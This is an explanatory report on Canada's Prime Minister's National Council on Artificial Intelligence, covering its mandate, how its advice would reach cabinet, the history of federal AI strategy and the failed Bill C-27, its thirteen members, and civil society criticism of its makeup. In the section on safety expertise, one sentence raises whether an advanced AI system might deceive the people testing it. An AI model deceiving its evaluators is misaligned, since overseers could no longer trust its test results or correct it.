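# Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence: mandate, members and the choices before it

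## The announcement of October 2026 and the strategy behind it

The Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence (the National Council) is a 13-member group that advises the Canadian government on artificial intelligence (AI). Prime Minister Mark Carney announced it in Ottawa on 2 October 2026, almost four months after launching AI for All, the country's national AI strategy. Its main job is to advise on how that strategy should develop. It is separate from the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 2019 and continues its work.

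Officially, the government launched the council because AI now reaches across sectors, industries and regions, so understanding it and using it well takes a wider range of expertise, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The council is meant to give “independent, practical advice” and bring together people from government and the private sector. This reason is fairly general and would have applied to any of the AI advisory groups Ottawa already had. The new council is at least the fourth such group under the Liberal government, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory* (2026). Within three days, Carney's office gave reporters a more specific reason, that “government action must match the speed of AI”. Carney would therefore take an active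 part in setting the council's agenda, paying particular attention to areas where departments' mandates overlap.

The government listed six subjects for the council, three of them economic. The first is adoption, the use of AI by businesses, public bodies or individuals, which the government wants to speed up. Another is fostering national champions, domestic companies that the government helps to grow large enough to compete abroad while staying based in Canada. The third is sovereign AI infrastructure, which means computing, cloud services, data and networks under Canadian control and law, although people disagree about how much control is enough. Much of that infrastructure is compute, the computing power (chiefly specialised chips in data centres) needed to train and run AI systems. The other three subjects are making AI safer, protecting democracy and ensuring that all Canadians prosper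 from AI.

Carney named 12 members and added a thirteenth, Patrick Pichette, ex officio, meaning that he sits on the council because of an office he holds. That office is presumably chief executive of the government's new Digital Transformation Agency, a post he had recently taken up, according to *Federal government launches new national AI council* (Riehl, 2026).

### Who does what in Ottawa

Two offices support the Canadian prime minister, who leads the cabinet (the group of ministers that settles government policy). The Prime Minister's Office (PMO) consists of political staff. The Privy Council Office (PCO) consists of public servants under the Clerk of the Privy Council, who also heads the whole public service. According to its *Raison d’être, mandate and role*, the PCO's job is to give non-partisan advice to the prime minister, other ministers and cabinet. In an account of its responsibilities,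 the PCO quotes Gordon Robertson, who as Clerk in 1971 described the PMO as “partisan, politically oriented, yet operationally sensitive”, and the PCO as non-partisan and concerned with operations, but alert to the politics.

The PMO has spoken publicly for the National Council, and a small team within the PCO supports its work. Policy decisions stay with the responsible ministers and their departments.

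Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) leads the AI strategy. Evan Solomon, Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, presented it in Montréal the day after its launch (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). He is also responsible for the federal development agency for southern Ontario. Carney's government created Canada's first AI minister post after the April 2025 election, according to Baker McKenzie's account of the strategy. ISED also serves the Minister of Industry, who was Mélanie Joly when the strategy came out.

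ISED cannot carry out AI for All alone, because its mandate overlaps with those of other departments. Under the strategy, the Department of Finance is to look for ways to encourage people to reinvest gains from technology companies in AI start-ups. An Office of Digital Transformation is to speed up AI purchasing across the federal government. Job placements for young people run through existing employment programmes, support for Indigenous languages runs partly through Canadian Heritage, and the security and intelligence agencies share the work on fraud and cyber defence. An AI minister does not run most of this work, but the prime minister can direct the ministers who do. A council attached to the prime minister is therefore a reasonable answer to the problem that the PMO described, although its standing depends heavily on how much attention a very busy prime minister gives it.

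### From research funding to a bill that never passed

Canada's first national AI strategy was a programme for researchers. The federal government announced it on 22 March 2017, with $125 million to be administered by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2017), a release from Amii, one of the beneficiaries, describes the aim as recruiting talent and getting universities in Montréal, Toronto-Waterloo and Edmonton to work together. CIFAR's *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* calls it the first national AI strategy in the world.

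The money went into research chairs (funded posts for leading academics) and three national AI institutes: the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The government was building on an existing strength, since Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, whose ideas underlie much of modern AI, had all worked in Canada. Bengio now sits on the National Council.

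A second phase began in 2021. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* divides it into three parts: commercialisation, which helps businesses develop and use AI; technical standards; and talent and research, which continued the work of the first phase. The shift from producing AI research to using it therefore began well before Carney took office, but how well it went is doubtful. ISED concedes in *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the text of AI for All, that innovation “has not yet translated into broad use”.

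The government pursued regulation separately. On 16 June 2022 it introduced Bill C-27, which combined two proposed privacy acts with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, Canada's first attempt at a comprehensive AI law. According to ISED's *Bill C-27 summary*, the AI act would have required those who developed or deployed “high-impact” AI systems to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and bias. An AI and Data Commissioner would have monitored companies and ordered third-party audits. The act would also have created offences for developing AI with unlawfully obtained data, for reckless deployment that poses serious harm, and for deploying AI with fraudulent intent to cause substantial economic loss. The commissioner was to support the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, whose department also promotes the AI industry.

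The House of Commons approved the bill in principle at second reading on 24 April 2023, in two votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112. The bill then went to committee and never left it. The Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) lists 34 committee meetings between 26 September 2023 and 26 September 2024, and nothing later. On 6 January 2025 the Governor General accepted a request from Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, to prorogue Parliament, or end its session. Prorogation ends all unfinished bills, as the law firm Blakes (2025) explains, and a government that wants one back has to reintroduce it at first reading.

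Prorogation ended the bill, but its year in committee suggests that it was already in some difficulty. Another law firm, McInnes Cooper (2025), recalls that many people were surprised to find AI rules in a bill mainly about privacy. Many also thought it a serious fault that the government had not significantly consulted industry or civil society beforehand.

Carney's government has not set out to replace the act with another general AI law. Baker McKenzie's lawyers expect legislation on selected problems instead, such as deepfakes (realistic AI-generated fakes of real people) and surveillance pricing (the use of personal data to decide what each customer pays). For everything else, the main federal statement on AI is a strategy, which places no legal duties on companies. Ministers can rewrite it at any time without a vote in Parliament, although they still need Parliament to approve new laws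 and new spending. The National Council's advice can therefore change the strategy much faster than it could change an act.

### The consultation of 2025

The government handled consultation differently the second time. In September 2025 Solomon launched a public consultation on a new strategy and appointed a temporary AI Strategy Task Force of 28 members to advise alongside it. The public could respond from 1 to 31 October and sent more than 11,000 submissions. ISED reports that 35% of participants were in information technology and cybersecurity, 20% in professional, scientific and technical services, and 15% in arts, entertainment and recreation. Smaller shares came from academia, health care and small and medium-sized businesses. It is unsurprising, given the subject, that the technology sector was the largest group, but its share limits how far ministers can cite the consultation as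 the voice of Canadians.

ISED asked how Canada could accelerate the safe adoption of AI, scale up AI champions and attract investment, strengthen sovereign digital infrastructure, and build public trust, skills and safety. The first three questions match, in order, the first three subjects that Carney gave the National Council a year later. The government's economic priorities were evidently in place before anyone had answered. The answers could still have had influence, since each subject leaves a great deal to settle. Participants asked for some fairly strong measures, including strict liability, risk-based certification and enforcement of compliance.

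It is hard to tell how much influence such requests had. The government used AI to sort the submissions, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, and its summary, published on 2 February 2026, contains little of the data or method behind its general findings. For example, the summary describes respondents who “strongly emphasized” the need for AI talent without making clear who they were or how many. ISED does link to a dataset from the consultation, which may let outsiders do some of the counting themselves.

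The timetable also drew criticism. In the summary, ISED called the consultation the largest in its history. Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, wonders how many more submissions a longer deadline might have brought, since short deadlines favour those with time and resources to spare. The Task Force's reports did not appear until early February, and Scassa points out that the public got no extension. These complaints about who got heard are fair, but they are milder than the complaint that hardly anyone had been consulted on the AI bill.

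### AI for All

The government previewed the six pillars of its strategy in an economic update in April 2026, and Carney launched the full document on 4 June at Toronto General Hospital. In his speech (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*), he presented the strategy as a response to several weaknesses. Few Canadian businesses use AI, and the country ranks near the bottom internationally for AI training, literacy and trust. Canada also depends heavily on foreign suppliers for computing, cloud services and data storage, and Carney warned that others could turn this dependence against it, as has happened with payment systems and supply chains.

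The release of the same day from the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) sets out three guiding principles, which the government has since called objectives: trust, opportunity and sovereignty. Two pillars belong to each. In the numbering of ISED's *Overview of Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, they are:

- Trust: protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy (pillar 1), and building partnerships with trusted countries (pillar 6).
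- Opportunity: giving people the skills and access to use AI (pillar 2), and spreading its use through businesses and public services (pillar 3).
- Sovereignty: building computing, data and talent under Canadian control (pillar 4), and helping Canadian AI companies grow (pillar 5).

Adoption links the three objectives of trust, opportunity and sovereignty. ISED reasons that Canadians will benefit from AI only if they use it, and will use it only if they trust it, so trust has to come first. But use alone is not enough, because the gains could go abroad or to a few people at home. The opportunity and sovereignty objectives are meant to keep the benefits in Canada and spread them.

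The strategy's most questionable assumption is that more trust will lead to more use. ISED describes low literacy and low trust as the main constraints on adoption, but in the same document it cites a Statistics Canada finding that most firms without AI do not see what it would add to their goods or services. Such a firm may trust AI and still have no reason to buy it. If these firms are more common than those held back by distrust, better safeguards will do less for adoption than the strategy assumes, although there may be other good reasons to have them.

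The six pillars cover a lot of ground, some of it thinly. A Canadian Press report carried by the magazine Darpan, *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026), called the strategy a high-level document, “light on timelines and details”. The lack of detail is partly deliberate. ISED writes that the pillars are meant to last but that how the government carries them out must adapt, so the strategy includes “a commitment to dynamism”. In the conclusion, the government promises to “review and update this plan” as AI develops.

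The strategy sets no date or procedure for a review and names no one to conduct it. In June 2026, it was therefore unclear who would tell the government if part of the plan had stopped making sense or advances in AI had made it outdated. The National Council can now take on that role, as Carney's first request to it in October was for advice on the “evolution” of AI for All.

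## What the council is asked to do and how its advice reaches a decision

In the launch release, Prime Minister Carney asked the National Council to do more than comment on AI for All. He expects it to advise on six subjects, ranging from adoption to prosperity for all Canadians, and to help generate “new ideas, partnerships, AI-focused missions, and initiatives”. The release does not define a mission. In innovation policy, a mission is usually a programme that steers public and private effort towards one goal by a set date, such as halving the wait for medical scans within five years. Such a programme would need a budget and a department to run it, so the council could at most propose one.

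### Advising and convening

Most of the mandate is advisory. The council is to “advise” in the English version and to make recommendations (“formulera des recommandations”) in the French version, Premier ministre du Canada's *Le premier ministre Carney lance le nouveau Conseil national sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). A recommendation is slightly stronger, since people can later ask whether the government accepted it. Neither version requires the government to reply.

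The council also has a convening role, which is to connect public and private organisations and look for ways they can act together. It is unclear whether the thinkers, investors and international experts it will "convene" are its own 13 members or a wider group. Either way, this work can have effects without any government decision. For example, a pension fund and a company that builds data centres could meet through the council and sign a deal that no minister has approved. Ministers stay accountable for policy decisions and implementation (Dino, 2026, *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation*), but a private deal is neither. Members' own business interests therefore matter at least as much in this role as in their advice.

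The mandate leans towards the economy. In a summary near the end of the release, the government lists competitiveness, adoption, government transformation, talent, research and sovereign infrastructure, all in support of “prosperity, opportunity, and sovereignty”. The three objectives of AI for All are almost the same, with trust in place of prosperity. The questions Carney puts to the council will be better evidence of its focus than one line in a press release, particularly as the government also promises experts on AI safety, governance and oversight in the same release.

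The council differs from the older Advisory Council at ISED mainly in who receives its advice, because their subjects are not clearly distinct. In The Canadian Press' *Mark Carney to take ‘active role’ in new AI advisory council* (2026), a PMO spokesperson described the older body as more focused on technical advice to the minister and the new one as taking an “all of government” approach. But under ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the older body already advises on labour markets, culture, democracy, national security and the use of AI in the public sector.

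### From a question to a decision

The government does not appear to have published a procedure for handling the council's advice, so the steps below combine what it has disclosed about the council with how it usually makes policy.

1. The prime minister chooses the questions. Carney will take a “hands-on role” in this, according to The Canadian Press' *Carney will play active role in AI advisory council* (2026). He can leave a question out or word it narrowly. It is unclear whether members can add questions of their own.
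2. The PCO team supports the work. It presumably gathers evidence, drafts papers and writes up discussions, which gives it some influence over what the members read and what the prime minister reads afterwards. It has no evident power to overrule the members, but the PCO also briefs the prime minister separately and can disagree with them there.
3. The members discuss the question and give their advice. They may well split, and it is unclear whether they vote or how they record dissent.
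4. The prime minister decides what to do with the advice. He can send it to a minister, ask for more work or drop it, and he has no known duty to explain his choice.
5. The responsible minister turns the advice into a proposal. Officials work out the cost and the legal position, consult other departments and often change the idea a good deal. A minister can hardly refuse something that the prime minister wants, but can delay or narrow it.
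6. Cabinet approves, amends or rejects the proposal. The prime minister chairs cabinet, so it rarely rejects a proposal that he firmly supports, but ministers can win exceptions for their own departments.
7. The finance minister and the prime minister decide whether the budget will pay for it. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees departments' spending and management, then examines the details.
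8. Parliament votes on the money and on any new law. Members of Parliament can amend a bill. They can also reduce or refuse the spending that the government requests, but they cannot increase it.

The PCO had senior staff working on AI well before the council existed. Hemmadi, in *Innovation department's top AI official elevated to new role in Privy Council* (July 2024), reported that Mark Schaan would move from ISED to become deputy secretary to the cabinet for AI. Schaan had chaired two of the Advisory Council's meetings in 2023. The launch release does not connect the new team with the deputy secretary's post. A team that reported to someone so senior would find it easier to get the council's advice onto cabinet's agenda than one working on its own.

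### A hypothetical example: where federal AI runs

Suppose Carney asked the council whether all the federal government's AI work should run in data centres under Canadian control. Nothing public suggests he has. The question would suit the council because it involves ISED's infrastructure plans, the Treasury Board's rules on government technology, the security agencies and every department that already uses a foreign cloud service.

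The wording of Carney's question would settle part of the answer. An American company's data centre in Québec is in Canada but may not be under Canadian control. If Carney asked only about location, the council could recommend a rule that such a company would meet easily. The PCO team would then have to find out which systems departments use now and what it would cost to move them. If the team relied on the departments' estimates, the council's members would probably see high figures, because departments have little reason to want the move.

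Some members might stress the danger of a foreign government cutting off a service or demanding data. Others might worry that public servants would lose access to the best AI models, which mostly run on American companies' computers. They might compromise by recommending Canadian control for sensitive data only, starting in 2029.

Carney could stop there, perhaps because of ongoing trade talks with Washington. If he went ahead, he might ask the AI minister and the president of the Treasury Board for a joint proposal. Their officials would have to define "sensitive", and a narrow definition could exempt most systems without anyone openly rejecting the council's advice. In cabinet, the defence minister might ask for an exception for systems shared with allies. The finance minister might fund only half of the move and delay its start until 2031.

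Parliament would have a fairly small part in this. The Treasury Board can set rules for departments by directive, so the government would probably need a vote only on the money. But a rule for private companies, such as banks, would probably need new legislation, which Parliament could debate and amend.

The final directive could be quite different from the council's recommendation, so someone who saw only the directive could not tell whether the council had asked for more, less or the same.

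### Legal footing and access to records

Carney set up the council by announcing it, and the launch release cites no statute or order in council, a formal decision that the Governor General makes on cabinet's advice. A prime minister can seek advice without either. But without a legal basis, the council cannot demand documents, compel witnesses or bind a minister. Carney could change its membership or its questions at any time, and a successor could stop calling meetings.

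Anyone in Canada who wants to see the council's work can request federal records under the Access to Information Act. The act covers the PCO, but the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in 2011 that it does not cover the PMO. A paper that the council's team keeps at the PCO is therefore easier to obtain than one held only by the prime minister's political staff.

The PCO could still refuse to release it. Under the act, an institution may withhold advice or recommendations prepared for it or for a minister, as well as accounts of deliberations in which ministers or public servants take part. This protection lasts 20 years, but it is discretionary, so the PCO could choose to release such records.

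One exception might help requesters. An institution cannot use this ground to withhold a report by an outside consultant or adviser, meaning someone who was neither a public servant nor on a minister's staff at the time. Most of the council's members seem to fit that description. But Patrick Pichette, the ex officio member, probably does not, and PCO staff may do much of the drafting, so the government could argue that a council report was partly the work of insiders. Minutes and short notes might not count as reports.

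The act protects cabinet confidences, such as memoranda to cabinet and records of ministers' discussions, more strongly. It mostly excludes them from access requests for 20 years, though people can request some background papers once the government has announced its decision. If a minister attached the council's recommendation to a memorandum, that copy could become secret even if the original at the PCO did not. In the data centre example, a requester might obtain the council's report and the final directive without learning why they differed.

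House of Commons committees have stronger powers because they can summon witnesses and order the government to produce papers, but they have to know that advice exists before they can ask for it.

### What is public so far

As of early December 2026, two months after the launch, the government does not appear to have published the council's terms of reference, named a chair, or announced any meetings, advice or new members. The length of members' terms, their pay and the council's budget are not public either. On its web page about federal AI advisory bodies, ISED directs readers to the Advisory Council's membership, terms of reference and meetings, but it gives only a short description of the National Council, mostly taken from the launch release. The table compares what is public about the two councils.

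| | Advisory Council on AI | National Council |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | The minister responsible for ISED | The prime minister announced them |
| Length of term | Two years, renewable for two more | Not public |
| Pay | Members serve voluntarily | Not public |
| Chair | Co-chairs, whom the minister appoints from among the members | Not public |
| Meetings | Four to six a year, or as required, by videoconference | Not public |
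| Conflicts of interest | Members recuse themselves where necessary, and the minutes record it | Not public |
| Staff support | ISED acts as secretariat | A small PCO team of unknown size |
| Reports | Need approval from both the council and ISED before publication | Not public |

The UK government's *AI Council Terms of Reference* set similar rules for an advisory body. Members served voluntarily for terms of up to three years, normally for no more than two terms, and two ministers invited the chair.

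The lack of news about meetings is weak evidence that the National Council has done nothing. If the National Council met as often as the Advisory Council, four to six times a year, it would have met only about once by now. The federal government can move faster, though. Its new council on AI and labour first met on 5 October, three days after Carney announced the National Council, and The Canadian Press reported the meeting the same day.

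The missing terms of reference are more concerning. Members need to know from the start how long they will serve, whether they may speak in public and when they must stay out of a discussion. Carney's officials may have told them this in private, but if so, outsiders can't check whether the council follows its own rules.

The Advisory Council's terms are public, but they state only that summaries of its discussions "could be published", and ISED's *Meeting summaries* has none between November 2023 and June 2025. The summaries generally do not identify which member held which view, but they are still useful. In June 2025, for example, Treasury Board officials presented the AI strategy for the public service, and members told them that complex procurement rules made it hard to work with private companies. If the PCO published similar summaries for the National Council, people could see what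 Carney had asked and compare the answers with later policy.

### The case for and against a council close to the prime minister

The main arguments for attaching the council to the prime minister are speed and reach across departments. In the data centre example, a council that advised only the AI minister would depend on that minister to persuade several colleagues, any of whom could stall. The prime minister can give them all the same deadline. Speed matters for AI because a new generation of models can appear while officials are still consulting each other about the last one.

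The council can get a question to Carney quickly, but most of the delay comes later, when officials draft proposals, cabinet considers them and the finance minister looks for money. The council shortens those stages only if Carney keeps pressing his ministers.

The argument against this arrangement is that it could weaken the independence the government promises in its description of the council. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's value comes from its independence, and that its first report left unresolved how that independence is “understood, secured and demonstrated”. The same criticism applies to the National Council. Carney announced its members, helps to choose its questions and receives its answers, and his government largely controls who else sees them. A member who wants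 to stay influential has some reason to avoid advice that Carney would dislike, even if nobody pressures them.

Outsiders may also think the council is just for show. According to Tech Policy Press' *Canada Needs Independent Researchers to Get AI Policy Right*, many people in civil society suspected this of the 2025 strategy process, partly because they believed the government had already made the important decisions. If the council's questions and answers both stay private, it will struggle to disprove that suspicion, even when its advice is excellent and Carney follows it.

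American experience suggests that a body can advise a head of government and still work in public. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which produced *NIST NAIAC Report Year 1* (2023), had 26 experts who advised the president and a White House office on AI. The report includes *Member Perspective* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), in which four members set out their own views, so readers could see that the committee's members differed. Congress had created the committee by statute, and a general law requires federal advisory committees to open most of their meetings and records to the public, so this openness did not depend on the president's goodwill. Canada has no general law of this kind.

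A reasonable objection is that publication makes advisers cautious. A prime minister considering an unpopular option may want frank advice before opponents and lobbyists hear about it. This is a good argument for delaying publication, but a weaker one for permanent secrecy. The government could publish each question when Carney asks it, and the council's recommendation once cabinet has decided, withholding details where national security or a company's confidentiality requires it. Carney would probably not need a new law, since the council's informal status lets him set most of its rules himself.

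## The thirteen members and the groups without a seat

The launch release from the Prime Minister of Canada names the National Council's members but does not give their posts or the reasons for choosing them. Reporters easily filled in the posts, because most of the members are well known in Canadian technology, finance or politics. But several hold more than one job, and the council's makeup looks different depending on which job is listed first. *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council* (Hemmadi, 2026), for instance, divides the members into researchers and investors in its headline but counts the same people among "industry experts" in the line below.

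### Members from universities and research institutes

Yoshua Bengio is a professor of computer science at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for his work on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. He now works mainly on AI safety. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on AI risks to inform governments, and he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it.

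Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University in the United States. She studies how law and technical design can make AI systems follow human rules and values. According to Dino, she is also a part-time visiting researcher at Google and a Vector Institute faculty member, and was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. She has proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the safety results it wants and licenses private firms to hold AI developers to them.

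Sanja Fidler is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Toronto who works on computer vision, which enables computers to interpret images and video. She used to lead a research lab at the chip company Nvidia. She has launched Veeda AI, a start-up that works on world models, which are AI systems that learn how physical surroundings behave and change.

Ajay Agrawal is an economist at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), he and two colleagues argue that AI lowers the cost of prediction, which makes human judgment and good data more valuable. He also co-founded the Creative Destruction Lab, which coaches science-based start-ups, and Intrepid Growth Partners, which invests in AI companies. As a member of the AI Strategy Task Force, he favoured "moonshot" AI projects, which would give Canada a reason to build wider infrastructure.

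Valérie Pisano is president and chief executive of Mila. She joined from a senior post at Cirque du Soleil, so her expertise is in running a research organisation rather than in AI science.

### Members from investment and business

John Graham is president and chief executive of CPP Investments, which invests the Canada Pension Plan's money. He has a doctorate in chemistry and worked in industrial research before moving into investing. CPP Investments is a federal Crown corporation (a state-owned company) but makes its investment decisions independently of ministers.

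Jordan Jacobs co-founded Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that specialises in AI start-ups. Before that he co-founded Layer 6, a machine learning company that TD Bank bought in 2018, and helped set up the Vector Institute.

Eric Lamarre is a special adviser and former senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. He co-wrote *Rewired* (2023), a guide for companies on using digital technology and AI. One of its main arguments is that companies gain little from buying tools unless they also reorganise their teams, data and processes. This is fairly directly relevant to the council's work on AI adoption.

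Louis Vachon led the National Bank of Canada, a large bank based in Montréal, from 2007 to 2021. He has experience lending to Canadian companies and running a heavily regulated business that has to justify its automated decisions to bank supervisors as well as customers.

Michelle Zatlyn co-founded Cloudflare, an American company whose network protects websites from attack and speeds them up. She grew up in Saskatchewan but built her career in the United States. She has direct knowledge of cybersecurity and internet infrastructure, and of why a Canadian founder might start a company abroad.

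### Members from government and politics

Thomas Pitfield is a senator and was previously Carney's principal secretary, a senior political adviser in the Prime Minister's Office. He also worked on digital strategy and voter data for several Liberal election campaigns.

Reports of the launch identify Jody Thomas as a former national security and intelligence adviser to the prime minister. She held that post from 2022 to 2024, and before that was the top public servant at the Department of National Defence. She knows how intelligence reaches a prime minister, and her work as adviser covered foreign interference in Canadian politics.

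Patrick Pichette, the ex officio member, was Google's chief financial officer and later a partner at the venture capital firm Inovia Capital. He is now chief executive of the government's Digital Transformation Agency, which Hislop (2026) calls Digital Transformation Canada in *Carney names AI council to advance Canada’s AI strategy*. On the task force, he wanted Canada to aim to be the world's cheapest safe provider of data centres. If he left the agency, his seat would presumably go to his successor.

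Riehl reports policy proposals from only Agrawal and Pichette, who had both served on the task force. Guessing the other members' views from their jobs is risky. For example, the law requires CPP Investments to seek the best return without undue risk, so Graham has a reason to resist political pressure to put more pension money into Canadian AI companies, even though some might expect him to support it.

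### How the balance changes with the counting rule

The table below sorts the members into four groups by main post, meaning the current job each has held longest. Affiliations, part-time work and newer ventures count as other roles. News reports describe Thomas and Vachon only by their former posts, so the table groups them by those. "Research" covers anyone who works at or runs a university or research institute. "Business" covers anyone who runs, ran or works for a company other than an investment firm.

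| Member | Main post on 2 October 2026 | Group | Other current roles | Group added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajay Agrawal | Professor, University of Toronto | Research | Co-founder, Creative Destruction Lab and Intrepid Growth Partners | Investment |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal | Research | Founder, LawZero | None |
| Sanja Fidler | Associate professor, University of Toronto | Research | Founder, Veeda AI | Business |
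| John Graham | Chief executive, CPP Investments | Investment | – | None |
| Gillian Hadfield | Professor, Johns Hopkins University | Research | Part-time visiting researcher, Google; faculty member, Vector Institute | Business |
| Jordan Jacobs | Co-founder, Radical Ventures | Investment | – | None |
| Eric Lamarre | Special adviser, McKinsey | Business | – | None |
| Patrick Pichette | Chief executive, Digital Transformation Agency | Government | – | None |
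| Valérie Pisano | Chief executive, Mila | Research | – | None |
| Thomas Pitfield | Senator | Government | – | None |
| Jody Thomas | Former national security and intelligence adviser | Government | – | None |
| Louis Vachon | Former chief executive, National Bank of Canada | Business | – | None |
| Michelle Zatlyn | Co-founder, Cloudflare | Business | – | None |

By main post, research is the largest group, with five of the 13 members. Business and investment together also have five. On this count the council looks balanced, and it compares well with its nearest American equivalent, the technology advisory council President Trump appointed in March 2026. That council's members included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Fortune (2026) counted only one academic researcher and two women among them. Carney chose five women.

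But the rule favours universities, because academics who start companies usually keep their professorships. Agrawal and Fidler may well spend more time on their ventures than on teaching. If their ventures count as their main posts, research falls to three members, while business and investment together rise to seven, a majority of the council. The last column of the next table counts each member once in every group where they have a current role.

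| Group | Main post only | Ventures first for Agrawal and Fidler | All current roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Investment | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Business | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Government | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 16 |

Eight of the 13 members have at least one current role in business or investment. Of the five researchers, only Bengio and Pisano have none. Counting past jobs would raise the figure to at least nine, because Pichette spent years at Google and Inovia. The count also excludes seats on company boards, so the figure could be higher.

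Some of these classifications are debatable. Hadfield does research at Google and does not manage anything there, so counting her with Zatlyn under business may seem unfair. Pisano could count as an executive because she runs an organisation with a large staff. Graham works for a public body, although few people would call him a public official. Under any reasonable classification, people with commercial roles make up between about two-fifths and two-thirds of the council.

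The government wants advice on how businesses adopt AI and how Canadian companies grow. People who have run or financed companies know things about this that a professor may not, so a commercial role is not a fault in itself. The count is more useful for showing which subjects the council knows less about.

### Safety, governance and the other subjects

Only two of the thirteen members, Bengio and Hadfield, work mainly on AI safety or governance. Both are the kind of expert the government promised, but two is not many for a council whose six subjects include safety and democracy.

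A looser count would include Thomas, who has dealt with national security; Zatlyn, whose company defends websites against attack; and Pisano, who manages researchers at Mila, some of whom work on AI safety. These members could help with parts of the problem, such as how criminals might use AI to break into a hospital's computers. But Bengio is the member best placed to answer whether an advanced AI system might deceive the people testing it. If he missed a meeting, the members present would have little technical knowledge of the subject.

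Two members out of 13 would rarely win a vote, but the council may not vote at all. Bengio is probably the most famous AI researcher in the country, and a prime minister would find it awkward if he resigned in protest. He may therefore have more influence than one vote would give him. His influence would be strongest on questions where the other members have no firm view, and weaker where a safety measure would slow adoption or cost Canadian companies money.

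The members' experience covers the remaining subjects unevenly. Adoption, national champions and infrastructure each have several members with relevant experience. On democracy, Thomas knows about foreign interference, and Pitfield knows election campaigns from the inside, but only from one party's side. No member works mainly on election administration, journalism or civil liberties. Agrawal can speak as an economist about whether all Canadians will prosper from AI, but no member has a reported post in a union, an anti-poverty group or a social agency.

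The council also appears to have no member who works in western or Atlantic Canada. Of the three national AI institutes, Mila has its chief executive on the council, and Vector has one of its faculty and one of its founders, but Amii, in Edmonton, has nobody comparable. This could matter particularly for data centres, because Alberta is a likely place to build them and they would affect its residents' electricity supply.

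### The open letter by AI by All

Soon after the launch, a campaign called AI by All (L'IA par tous in French) published an open letter to Carney, Solomon, Joly and the council's members, titled *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*. The campaign welcomes the council but asks the government to change who sits on it. The organisers accept the government's stated reason for the council, the need for a wider range of expertise and experience, but ask whose experience the government means.

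The campaign sorted the members by main sectors and perspectives in a 16-page visual analysis. It found that researchers, investors, consultants, technology companies and government were all well represented, while civil society and community-based organisations had "no clearly designated representation". It also noted that the announcement identified no dedicated representation for Indigenous Peoples, labour, disability communities, equity-seeking communities (groups that face discrimination or exclusion) or youth.

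The point about designation is weaker than it sounds, because the launch release gives only names. It does not designate anyone to represent business or science either, and a member could be disabled or Indigenous without the release mentioning it. The members' positions are better evidence. They support the campaign's main finding if "civil society" means advocacy and community groups, but the finding would be wrong if the term covered all non-profit organisations, including Mila and LawZero. The narrower meaning seems fairer here, because neither organisation exists to speak for people affected by AI.

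AI by All bases its case on knowledge as well as fairness. Its letter lists subjects in which the council lacks expertise: the history of social policy, the effects of digital technology on young people's mental health, AI's harm to the environment, and how inequality becomes part of institutions. AI by All also argues that civil society groups can represent people who will never enter an AI lab or a boardroom. The government could meet the first argument by appointing a psychologist and a historian of social policy, who might have no connection with any community group, but the second requires members who answer to a group outside government.

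The campaign's leading demand is wider representation on the council. It wants Indigenous Peoples to participate on a "Nation-to-Nation basis", in a way designed with First Nations, Inuit and Métis governments and organisations. It also wants "meaningful representation" for labour, young people, disability communities, equity-seeking groups, human rights organisations, non-profits, independent media, civil society and groups that work directly with affected communities. The campaign wants this role to be permanent, and it criticises consultation that starts only after the government has shaped the major decisions.

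It is unclear how much support the letter has. It is written on behalf of "undersigned" organisations, academics and community leaders, but its signature counter showed zero on 14 October. This is only weak evidence that the letter lacked support. It links to a newspaper article of 12 October, so it was probably only a day or two old, and the counter may not have been working yet. Without a later figure, it is safest to treat the letter as the position of its organisers. The council's membership appears unchanged since the launch, so the government does not seem to have met the demand.

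### An older complaint

Civil society groups had objected in larger numbers to Ottawa's earlier choice of AI advisers. In October 2025 more than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter against the government's "national sprint" on AI, according to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI*. ICLMG, a coalition of civil liberties groups, considered the AI Strategy Task Force heavily skewed towards industry, with very few members able to speak about wider ethical, social and political effects. In the text published by BCCLA, a civil liberties association in British Columbia, the signatories object to the shortage of rights and civil liberties representatives on the task force and cite Solomon's stated wish to move away from "over-indexing" on preventing harm.

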